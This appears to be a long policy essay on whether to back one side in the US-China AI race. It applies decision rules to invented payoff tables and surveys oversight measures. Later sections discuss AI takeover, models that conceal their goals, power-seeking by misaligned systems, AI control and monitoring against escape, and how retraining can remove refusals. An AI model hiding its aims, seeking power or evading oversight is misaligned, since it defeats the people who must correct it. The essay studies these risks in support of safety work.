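Readers also objected that OscarD treated the values of today's Chinese leaders as permanent, although the leadership's outlook has changed dramatically several times in the last century. OscarD answered that superintelligence could let rulers lock in their values. A contributor to *China Derangement Syndrome* likewise fears that an AI-enabled surveillance state could fix current Chinese ideology in place and prevent moral improvement, and thinks this is less likely in territory controlled by the United States. Because this argument is about power and technology,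 China's past reforms are only partly relevant to it.

Those reforms can also support a pessimistic reading. *Beating China to ASI* (ASI means superintelligence) describes Deng Xiaoping as a pragmatist who allowed as much economic and personal freedom as would make China productive, and withheld any political freedom that threatened the party. If he liberalised to make China productive, a leader whose machines did all the work would have less reason to grant freedom. Such a leader would also have less reason to fear freedom, as OscarD hopes. Deng's record cannot show which effect would be stronger.

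American voters can replace their leaders every few years, which is an advantage if AGI arrives slowly enough for them to react. But an American leader could also lock in power. When readers raised the weakening of American democracy, OscarD agreed that the danger was real and that AI could make it worse, but preferred a country at risk of autocracy to one that is already autocratic. That preference is reasonable when comparing today's governments. Over a very long future the advantage could fade, because a democracy with a 1% chance of collapsing for good each year would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 460 years.

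The two sides also disagree about which country would share the wealth from AGI more evenly. Defenders of China expect a nominally communist party to distribute it more evenly than American companies would, and they point to decades of rising inequality in the United States. Their opponents note that Xi Jinping has criticised "welfarism" and prefers investing in industry to supporting consumers. OscarD worries that people whose labour is no longer useful will be neglected unless they can vote, but would be surprised if the United States let its own people fall into great deprivation.

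China ranked 68th of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report, with a score of 5.9 for how people rate their lives, compared with 6.7 in Taiwan and 6.0 in South Korea. The gap with these democratic neighbours is modest, and part of it may come from China's lower income. China came first in a 2023 Ipsos poll, but Ipsos surveyed people online and so missed much of the poorer half of the population.

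China and the United States both have records of serious abuses. Critics of China cite the mass detention of Uyghurs, the crackdown in Hong Kong and heavy censorship. Critics of the United States cite its foreign wars, Guantanamo Bay and its spying on allied leaders. A contributor to *What are the arguments that support China building AGI if* believes that China has lately been the better steward of global AI safety, and sees no general ambition to expand across the western Pacific. But the same writer expects China to take Taiwan, which would matter more to the people of Taiwan than almost anything else in the comparison.

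#### Good for whom

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A US official may ask what would be best for Americans, a Brazilian what would be best for Brazil, and a utilitarian what would be best for everyone who will ever live. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the first kind of question in a formal model of two countries. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. With the 2024 blogger's figures for a race, W is only about 0.16. For a government that expects the winner to dominate the loser forever, W is close to 1, and racing looks attractive at much lower odds.

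The same model subtracts a separate penalty, C, for losing control, which can be larger than the benefit of winning. The blogger values extinction at 0, which ignores the people it would kill. With the blogger's original figures, a penalty of 1 makes little difference, because racing and not racing are about equally dangerous. But if China's risk without a race is 10%, the same penalty raises the advantage of holding back from about 0.01 to about 0.06. The worse a catastrophe is, the more the decision depends on whether racing makes one more likely.

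### When it makes no difference who leads

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, reject the whole comparison. On the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, the page *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have* answers its own question with "No." They argue that current techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that developers will not get the repeated attempts they would need to learn how. The operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, which they neglected, but AI developers have neither. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that good intentions would not help, because an AI does not acquire its preferences from whoever is closest to it.

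In the formula this means that dF and dD are both close to 1. F and D are then both close to 0, so the values vF and vD barely matter. With the blogger's values of 0.95 and 0.80 and the same risk under every leader, replacing a Chinese leader with an American one is worth about 0.13 if the risk is 15%. Even removing the whole risk under the Chinese leader would be worth slightly less. If the risk is 95%, the same replacement is worth less than 0.01, about as much as lowering the risk by one percentage point.

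If every leader is sure to lose control of superintelligence, racing to build it has zero value, and so does standing aside while someone else builds it. Only preventing everyone from building it is worth anything, so Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt. Their argument gives the United States no reason to prefer a Chinese lead to its own.

At the opposite extreme, a commenter on *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* argues that safe superintelligence from any country would be a success for everyone, though humanity would give up its sovereignty to the system. If so, vF and vD are about equal, and only the chance of catastrophe matters. The argument holds only if the system is benevolent towards everyone, because a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed one government could be safe for that government and terrible for others.

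The investor Marc Andreessen takes nearly the opposite position to Yudkowsky and Soares. Transformer quotes him writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In the formula, he puts vD very low and treats the other dangers as smaller. With those inputs, racing is right at almost any odds. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore mainly about whether anyone can control the technology, and better information about Chinese government would not help resolve it.

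The leader's identity can matter even when the risk of catastrophe is high. Suppose that a careless leader has a 99% chance of catastrophe and a careful one 95%. Humanity is then five times as likely to survive under the careful leader, which matters far more than the difference between futures worth 0.80 and 0.95. Identity is irrelevant only if care makes no difference to the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to saying that it makes none, because they think the necessary science is missing. Someone who is very worried about alignment but thinks that careful work would help still has a strong reason to care who leads, and should look first at how a developer tests its systems and whether it would stop, which matter much more than its nationality.

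## Choosing a strategy when the odds cannot be trusted

An adviser needs to know roughly how likely the favoured actor is to lead in order to use the break-even probability. The 2024 simulation estimated a 53% chance that the United States would win, but one reader's change to how it sampled dates would have raised that to about 84%. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when probabilities are this unreliable, and these rules can lead to different choices.

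### One table and three rules

Suppose an adviser can back a leader, do leader-neutral work (research and safeguards that help whoever leads), or do neither. The values below are invented. As before, 0 is extinction and 1 is a future in which nobody had to hurry.

| Option | Favoured actor leads | Disfavoured actor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Back a leader | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Leader-neutral work | 0.80 | 0.65 |
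| Neither | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Backing a leader gives the best result if the favoured actor wins, because its lead is longer, and the worst if the rival wins, because the rival has been racing too.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If p is the chance that the favoured actor leads, the expected value is 0.50 + 0.36p for backing a leader and 0.65 + 0.15p for leader-neutral work. If the adviser's choice has no effect on p, backing a leader is better only when p is above 0.71. Doing neither is never best, since leader-neutral work has a higher value in both columns.

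Maximin, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed, needs no probabilities. The adviser chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Leader-neutral work has a worst result of 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.58 for the other two options, so the adviser chooses it.

Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, also requires no probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances. The adviser chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

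| Option | Regret if the favoured actor leads | Regret if the disfavoured actor leads | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back a leader | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Leader-neutral work | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Leader-neutral work wins again, narrowly ahead of doing neither and well ahead of backing a leader.

However, ignoring probabilities can mean ignoring useful information. Suppose the adviser could find out who would lead before choosing a strategy. With p at 0.6, the adviser would back the favoured actor in the good case and do leader-neutral work in the bad one, for an average of 0.776 instead of 0.740. An adviser who followed maximin would see no value in this information, because the worst result is 0.65 with or without it. Savage objected that maximin could lead people to ignore even extensive information, as Sadler (2015) recounts in *Minimax and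 the value of information*. Giovanni Parmigiani later suggested that minimax regret has the same flaw.

### When the choice changes who leads

Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* works through whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying one on a dry day is a small nuisance and getting soaked is much worse, so it makes sense to take it. The calculation is easy partly because the umbrella has no effect on the weather, whereas people back a leader in order to affect who leads.

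Even an obvious-looking rule can fail when the choice affects the odds. Titelbaum points out that "choose the option that does better in every possible circumstance" sometimes gives very bad advice. Nuclear deterrence is a standard example. Having missiles may make war less likely, but the rule doesn't account for this. It recommends disarming because, whether or not war comes, a country would rather not have paid for missiles.

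Suppose the favoured actor has a 60% chance of leading if nobody backs it. Leader-neutral work is then worth 0.740. Backing the actor is worth 0.752 if its chance rises to 70%, but only 0.734 if its chance rises to 65%. The two strategies break even at just under 67%. The choice therefore depends on whether a campaign would add five percentage points or ten, and nobody has measured that for any campaign.

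This difference has no effect on a maximin choice. If backing raised the favoured actor's chance from 60% to 99%, it would be worth 0.856, far more than the alternative, but a follower of maximin would still reject it because its worst result would be 0.50.

The regret table compares the options within each column, as if the actor named at the top would have led whatever the adviser did. It therefore leaves out the case in which the favoured actor lost because nobody backed it, the case that advocates of backing a leader worry about most.

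The usual fix is to define the circumstances as things the choice cannot influence. Skyrms (1990) says in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Savage's theory gives the right answers when the acts have no causal influence on the circumstances. Here that means splitting the table into three columns.

| Option | Favoured actor leads regardless | Favoured actor leads only if backed | Disfavoured actor leads regardless | Largest regret |
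| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back a leader | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Leader-neutral work | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

With chances of 60%, 10% and 30%, the expected values are the same as before. But backing a leader is now the better choice under minimax regret, because leader-neutral work does badly in the middle column.

That result only weakly supports backing a leader, because the regret figures would be the same if the middle column had a one-in-a-million chance. Someone using minimax regret therefore either leaves out the adviser's influence on the race or counts it in full, however small it is. Maximin still favours leader-neutral work. Under either rule, an adviser who thinks the choice will affect who leads has to estimate by how much.

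### Testing a strategy against many futures

Robust decision making is a way to use rough estimates without trusting any one of them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it for situations in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls this deep uncertainty. The question of who should lead in AI has all three problems.

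Lempert and colleagues use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one guess about the world with one strategy. Analysts then search for futures in which a promising strategy fails, revise the strategy and search again. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of the different people involved.

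They usually measure performance by regret, but they don't simply minimise the maximum regret, because Savage himself listed serious defects in that rule. It can overreact to very unlikely disasters. In a group, it counts a view held by one person as much as one held by a thousand, and members can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give each possibility.

An early application compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for cleaner technology. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe how Robalino and Lempert tested the policies under 1,611 sets of assumptions and then concentrated on the five assumptions that mattered most. The combination did better when it was at least moderately likely both that climate damage would be severe and that people would learn about new technologies and production would get cheaper with scale. The analysis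 showed the conditions under which each policy was better, which is more useful than a single recommendation to people who disagree about those conditions.

A small version of this for AI leadership needs only nine futures. Each pairs the favoured actor's chance of leading without backing (40%, 60% or 80%) with the amount backing adds to it (zero, five or ten percentage points).

| Chance without backing | Leader-neutral work | Backing adds nothing | Backing adds 5 points | Backing adds 10 points |
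| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.680 |
| 60% | 0.740 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
| 80% | 0.770 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.824 |

Leader-neutral work is better in five of the nine futures, and backing a leader is better in the other four. The two are nearly tied on their worst results, with leader-neutral work falling at most 0.054 short of the best option and backing a leader at most 0.066 short. Backing an underdog is a mistake in every case, and backing a strong favourite is right in every case. How much a campaign would achieve is worth investigating only in the middle row.

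The tie also depends on how badly a race goes if the rival wins. If provocation cut the value of that outcome from 0.50 to 0.40, backing a leader could fall short by as much as 0.126, more than twice the worst shortfall of leader-neutral work.

### Several groups, each with its own favourite

The analysis so far assumes one adviser, but in practice many groups can start a campaign without coordinating. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action that affects everyone. Each group estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The group that acts therefore tends to be the one that overestimated the value most.

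Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and none of the groups is selfish. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Public campaigns for racing fit this model in one respect. If any group claims in public that the first to build superintelligence will rule the world, rivals will hear it and may speed up. Even if nine out of ten groups decide that publishing this claim would do more harm than good, the tenth will still publish it if it disagrees.

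The situation also differs from the one Bostrom and colleagues analyse, because they assume that the value of the action does not depend on who takes it. Groups with different favourites are taking different actions, which makes matters worse because their efforts can cancel out. If one group raises its favourite's chance of leading from 60% to 70%, and a second group, backing a rival, pushes it back to 60%, the first group's world is worth 0.716. It would have been worth 0.740 if both had done leader-neutral work. This can happen even when both groups have estimated their own influence correctly. Bostrom and colleagues mention the danger of a wasteful tug-of-war between groups that disagree.

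The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an uncomfortable example of one person choosing which side to back. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

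Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which well-meaning groups become less willing to act alone. One way for a group to follow it is to assume that it is the most optimistic of all those able to act, then check whether the action still looks good. In one version of their model, where actions are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, two groups should each act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 times the typical error in such estimates. With four groups, the threshold rises to the full typical error.

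Backing a leader had an advantage of only 0.012 in the favourable case above. If campaigns' true values and the errors in estimating them both typically vary by 0.02, that advantage is just above the threshold for two groups (0.011) and well below the threshold for four (0.020).

Groups can also agree on a procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks together. The moratorium lasted until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a majority vote among everyone able to act, but they point out that it would exclude anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the work was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would likewise leave out most of the people who refused to develop frontier AI.

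The obvious objection is that people who ignored the majority have done the world a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may support it. They answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that mavericks were useful when other pressures made people too obedient. Few such pressures restrain the AI race today, since investors and governments are urging companies to go faster.

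### Keeping options open

Some choices are easier to reverse than others. A group can spend a year on leader-neutral work and start backing a leader afterwards. If it instead spends the year persuading the world that AI is a race for domination, it can stop, but the Chinese government will already have heard the message.

A choice that leaves others available has option value, which can be estimated from the table. Suppose the favoured actor starts at 60% and the adviser thinks it equally likely that backing would add 15 points or nothing. Backing now is worth 0.770 in the first case and 0.716 in the second, an average of 0.743, slightly better than the 0.740 from leader-neutral work. But if the adviser will know which case is true after a year of leader-neutral work, they can then back the actor in the first case and continue leader-neutral work in the second. That plan is worth 0.770 or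 0.740, an average of 0.755. Waiting is therefore the best plan, even though backing is better than leader-neutral work if the adviser must commit today.

This assumes that backing a leader works as well a year later. If the delay cuts the possible gain from 15 points to 10, waiting is still slightly better, at 0.746. If the gain falls below about eight points, waiting is worse. Chip factories take years to build and an early lead in AI research may grow, so advocates of racing could reasonably claim that backing a leader quickly becomes less effective. They would then have to explain why the adviser would learn so little in the meantime.

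Lempert and colleagues recommend adaptive strategies, which start with one set of actions and specify in advance what evidence would change them. For example, a company might launch a product in a test market and expand only if it sells. An adviser doing leader-neutral work could decide beforehand to switch to backing the favoured actor if its chance of leading passed some level. On the payoffs here, that level is 71% if backing adds nothing to the odds, 63% if it adds five points and 54% if it adds ten. Evidence about whether the favoured actor slows down when ahead would change these thresholds, because it bears on whether that actor's lead is worth 0.86.

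Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice, and note that a reputation for inflexibility can win concessions from others. Their most successful strategies deliberately close off some future options. A government might want to make it difficult for its successors to sell chips to a rival or abandon safety tests.

### Consequences nobody can weigh

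Even an adviser who can estimate the next five years well knows very little about the next five centuries. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about remote consequences. In one kind, the unknown effects balance. Helping an old lady across the road changes the timing of other people's journeys, which may affect which children they conceive, and perhaps whether a murderous dictator lives in the next century. But not helping her could just as easily have the same effect, so these possibilities give no reason to choose either way.

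In other cases there are reasons to expect one option's long-run effects to be better, reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The charity saves children's lives and so probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. There is no reason to think these arguments balance exactly, so treating the two conclusions as equally likely would be arbitrary.

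No one has a method for comparing the possible results of backing an AI leader on a single scale. A careful leader might use its advantage to prevent a catastrophe, and a democratic one might leave later generations free to correct mistakes. But backing a leader might also teach every government that the goal is to dominate the others, or create a project that a future president could use against voters.

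One response is to choose a best-guess probability and act on it. Greaves takes seriously the alternative that a rational person in this position holds a whole set of probabilities, and she considers what such a person may do. If an adviser's set includes both a five-point and a ten-point gain from backing, starting from 60%, then leader-neutral work is better with the five-point gain and backing is better with the ten-point gain. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another option beats it on every probability in the set, so both are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an option is ruled out if another beats it on even one probability, so neither is permissible. On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either is permissible.

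Doing neither loses under all three rules, because leader-neutral work is better at every probability in the set. Being clueless about which of two good options to choose is therefore no reason to do nothing. This would change only if leader-neutral work hurt the favoured actor's chances, and with these payoffs it would have to cut them from 60% to about 33% before doing nothing became better.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If so, even helping an old lady across the road is a hard case, and the difficulty applies to every choice, not only those about AI.

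### The case against robustness

Leader-neutral work does well under most of these rules, which counts in its favor but is also a reason to question the rules.

The recommended choice depends heavily on which options and futures are listed. Suppose a fourth option joins the original table, an all-out race worth 0.97 if the favoured actor leads and 0.10 if it doesn't. Nobody using minimax regret would choose it, because its largest regret is 0.55. But adding it raises the largest regret of leader-neutral work to 0.17, while backing a leader stays at 0.15 and becomes the recommended choice. Gray notes in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance* that, of eight decision rules, minimax regret is the only one under which adding or removing an option can change the order of the others.

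Adding futures has similar effects. The nine-future table could include a case in which strict chip controls raised the favoured actor's chance from 40% to 90%. Leader-neutral work would then have a largest regret of 0.114, and backing a leader would look more robust. Splitting the three-column table again could add a favoured actor that leads only if nobody backs it, perhaps because the campaign would provoke a much stronger rival effort. Backing would then have a largest regret of 0.30, and the recommendation would return to leader-neutral work.

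Maximin also depends on how the outcomes are listed. The payoffs here average over the chance of a catastrophe, which exists under any leader. If an analyst listed catastrophe as a separate outcome, the worst result of every option would be 0, and maximin would rank them all equally.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most vulnerable when the scenarios are not diverse enough. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. That helps only with futures people can imagine. For example, a list written in 2015 would probably have left out the possibility that a hedge fund's side project would become a leading Chinese AI developer.

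Mogensen and Thorstad raise a deeper objection, that measures of robustness may implicitly rely on probabilities. Finding that leader-neutral work is better in five of nine futures is useful only if the nine deserve roughly equal weight, and deep uncertainty is supposed to mean that nobody can assign such weights. They think the objection may have an answer.

They also defend choosing a strategy that is good enough in most futures by comparing it to approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Here, a strategy gets one vote for each future in which it performs acceptably. In the nine-future table, if acceptable means within 0.05 of the best, leader-neutral work and backing a leader get eight votes each. If it means within 0.04, backing a leader drops to seven, so the result depends on a difference of 0.01 on an invented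 scale.

A final complaint is that robustness favours timid options. Lempert and colleagues concede that it suits people who care a good deal about avoiding losses, but not an entrepreneur who will risk a lot for great wealth or a leader who regards the present order as intolerable. It also doesn't suit some advocates of racing, who believe that a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny, or that every disfavoured leader would lose control of its systems whatever anyone did beforehand.

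If they are right, the second column of the original table should contain something like 0.10 in every row. Backing a leader would then be at least as good as leader-neutral work under either leader and better under the favoured one, even if it did not change the odds. Leader-neutral work does better in these examples because it makes the wrong leader less dangerous, raising the value of that outcome from 0.58 to 0.65. Someone who prefers racing should be able to explain why that improvement is impossible, or small compared with how much a campaign could change the odds.

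## Measures that help whoever leads, and measures that entrench the leader

Unlike the options in the invented tables above, real measures do not come with assigned values, and some that people call safety work mainly protect whoever is ahead.

### Testing a measure

One way to test a measure is to list the plausible leaders and ask, for each, whether the measure would improve the outcome if that actor led, and whether it would change who leads or the size of the lead. The list has to include unwelcome leaders: a careless company, a rival state, a thief, and a small group that has taken over someone else's project.

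As before, F is the value of a future led by the favoured actor, and D is the value of one led by the disfavoured actor. A leader-neutral measure raises both F and D. A leader-entrenching measure enlarges or protects the lead of whoever holds it, so it may raise F and lower D. Some measures have a little of both effects. Export controls fit neither description well, because they favour one country whether or not it is ahead.

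| Measure | Under a careful leader | Under a careless or hostile leader | Effect on the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published alignment research | Safer systems | Safer but more obedient systems | Small, unless it also makes models more useful |
| Shared evaluation methods | Earlier warnings | Earlier warnings, if anyone runs the tests | Small |
| Outside audits and safety cases | Fewer mistakes | Less corner-cutting, where the law applies | Slightly shorter |
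| Whistleblower protection | Little change | More misconduct comes to light | None |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Protection from insiders and spies | Protection from the leader, if outsiders do the checking | None |
| Models that refuse to help seize power | Little change | An obstacle, until the leader retrains the model | None |
| Security of model weights | More time for safety | A safer monopoly | Longer |
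| Pooled computing power | More time for safety | More power to abuse | Longer |
| Classified safety research | Safer systems | No benefit | Slightly longer |
| Required access to near-frontier models | Less time for safety | Others can resist | Shorter |

Many of these entries depend on a condition, such as who does the checking or whether a law applies to the leader, and that condition often determines whether the measure is worth supporting.

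### Outside checks

A published method for testing whether a model deceives its testers works on any developer's model. Shared methods might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that today's assessments are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. But capability tests also show rivals how close they are, and in the models of racing states described earlier, this can tempt both to cut safety. Methods for testing a developer's precautions have less of this drawback.

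A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay already depends on whether it and its competitors can make strong arguments of this kind, so an agreed standard for them would make the promise easier to judge. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) list compulsory safety cases among measures that could reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human misuse of AI. Others include risk assessments by third parties with full access, clear liability for harm, and rules requiring cloud providers to know their customers. They see no clear reason to expect that a measure that works well against takeover would increase misuse. They also warn that governments have little evidence to go on if they regulate early, but may act too late if they wait for more.

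Laws requiring audits have been hard to pass. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, does not require outside audits. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks. A law like SB 53 applies to careful and careless American companies alike, and someone who cannot choose which of them leads should want that. But it does little about a developer in Beijing, and a state would struggle to enforce it against a federal project.

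Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can examine its unreleased models, where a leader's real advantage may lie. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Access alone is not enough. During their pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a serious flaw, but as of October they had still not verified OpenAI's fixes. A voluntary scheme also leaves out companies that do not join, and those are the disfavoured leaders an adviser should worry about most.

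It matters a great deal who appoints the inspectors. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's summary of a report on how small groups could seize power with AI, raised the cynical possibility, without endorsing it, that politicians would respond to the danger by installing their own allies to supervise the companies. They might even race harder against China to make sure that any takeover is by someone on their side. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes more generally that a government can gain control at the people's expense, although control is not always zero-sum and several parties can lose it at once. An inspector who answers only to the president strengthens the president as well as the safety rules. Using several auditors who answer to different bodies would reduce this problem.

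Whistleblowers can reveal things that a company hides from its auditors. Legal protection for them is close to purely leader-neutral wherever courts enforce it, but it becomes less effective as AI takes over the work, because fewer people are left who could come forward. Davidson warns that a project could use AI systems to develop weapons, with no need for human workers who might expose it.

Checks for secret loyalties have a similar weakness. They help against coups and AI takeovers because in both cases testers are looking for an aim that the system hides. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. *AI-enabled coups* warns that finding a hidden loyalty could be very difficult if the project is technologically far ahead of its overseers. Advocates of a large lead value the time it provides for safety, but it also makes the leader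 harder to inspect.

### Models that refuse to help seize power

A developer can train a model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, the company asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Such refusals take almost nothing from a careful leader, but they could deprive plotters of the AI workforce they wanted to use in place of soldiers and officials.

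The rule restrains plotting by customers, officials and most employees much better than plotting by the people who control training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superhuman system firmly committed to resisting misuse would usually succeed. But the methods that train a model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing, and today a small amount of further training is often enough. For the rule to restrain the people who control training too, someone else would have to be able to check how they had trained the model.

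Developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained without refusals, for internal tests. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor asked why anyone needs such a model, since it gives an insider a ready-made tool. Another agreed that companies could probably do without one by adapting a copy of a model for a particular test and then deleting the copy's weights.

Refusals also conflict with corrigibility, the safety aim of building systems that people can correct and give new goals, because a system that resists its owner may also resist repairs. But a fully correctable system will serve whoever takes it over. Customers may also dislike refusals, as the Pentagon did. And a rule against illegal seizures of power does not stop an elected leader who changes the law first.

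### An obedient AI and a tyrant

Alignment research seems to be the clearest example of a measure that helps whoever leads, though it could also help entrench a bad leader. If researchers publish a way to stop AI systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them, every developer can use it to reduce the risk of losing control. It would also help a tyrant, who needs systems that reliably do what their owner wants.

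Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who also wrote the case against racing discussed earlier, call this the AGI alignment dilemma. By AGI they mean something close to superintelligence, a system far better than humans at every kind of intellectual work and able to dominate everybody. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned system would have a reason to take it from humans. An aligned one would give that power to the people it obeys, and the authors think probably nobody can be trusted with so much.

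One objection is that a misaligned system may not seek power very strongly. It might act on many small habits learned in training rather than maximise a single goal, or it might have a more direct way to reach its goal than gaining power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the habits training selects for usefulness can include seeking power, and that a system able to do many things at once could pursue its goal directly while gathering power. They accept that a system with limited goals, such as "have fun tonight", would be less dangerous than one told to maximise pleasure without end.

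They also argue that aligned AI need not lead to misuse. A system is always aligned with somebody's goals, and one that served everyone whose interests matter morally would have no outsiders to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too imprecisely for a dictator to steer it through a long plan. Partial alignment could also leave both dangers in place, if it barely lowered the risk of takeover but let someone use the system for one catastrophic attack.

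Alignment can be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its owner's current goals but does not update when those goals change, while a dynamically aligned system does. A dictator would get much more out of dynamic alignment, because long plans change along the way. But static alignment can turn into misalignment, which brings back the danger of an AI takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several current methods probably make misuse easier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that a variant called constitutional AI, in which a model gives the feedback, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering changes the patterns of activity inside a model to make it more or less honest, or more or less inclined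 to seek power. All three methods also work for someone with bad intentions.

Anyone who can type a question to a model can try to jailbreak it, but retraining it requires a fine-tuning service or the weights, and changing its internal activity requires the weights. A leader has all of this access, as does a thief who copies the weights. Safeguards that prevent misuse by the public therefore may not prevent misuse by whoever leads.

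Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would put more effort into robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, and into AI control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is trying to subvert its developers. They propose a programme of "worst-case AI safety" to prevent takeovers without giving anyone fine-grained control of AI. They do not conclude that alignment research should stop, but they want papers on alignment to discuss how a malicious actor could use the technique. They also want pre-release tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the model.

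AI control has some of the same problem. Monitoring that stops a model from escaping a careful company would also stop it from escaping a dictator. But control is less useful to a dictator than alignment, because it restrains the model without making it good at carrying out orders.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

Whether the trade is worth making depends on which would be worse, a human who uses AI to take over the world or an AI that takes over for itself. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse.

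He expects a typical future AI to meet human moral standards better than a person chosen at random, because developers reward AI systems for being helpful and kind, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and life still does. Developers can also monitor AI systems' behaviour, and even some of their thinking, much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

The relevant comparison is between the humans and the AI systems that would actually seize power, not between ones picked at random. People also know much less about what an AI might value than about what a human might. As an invented example, suppose moral quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI. Suppose also that anyone who scores below −2 seizes power if they can. Humans who do so then average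 about −2.4, and AI systems that do so average about −2.9. Although AI is better on average in this example, the AI systems that seize power are worse than the humans who do, because AI values vary more.

Davidson thinks this picture is too gloomy about AI, because seizing power depends more on whether someone respects rules and other people's rights than on how good their ultimate goals are. Training might fail to make an AI cooperative but still give it fairly good goals. In the example, if the least cooperative 7% of AI systems seize power and cooperativeness has only a 0.3 correlation with good values, the values of the AIs that take over average about −0.2, far better than those of the humans. With these numbers, the AI is the worse ruler only if the correlation is above roughly 0.87, and nobody knows the true correlation.

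He expects a person who seizes control of the world to be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and perhaps sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks an AI is less likely to have these traits. But an all-powerful ruler might become kinder because cruelty would no longer be useful. He also thinks an AI capable of taking over would make fewer enormous mistakes than a human would, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

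He himself raises the most serious problem for his view. Developers are running out of internet text and will train future systems more on tasks such as writing software, with automatic rewards for success. Those rewards favour productivity and persistence, and an AI with such drives might fill the future with activity that has little value to humans. As one remedy, he suggests training a programming model in a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and is sometimes graded on how it treats them.

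#### The replies

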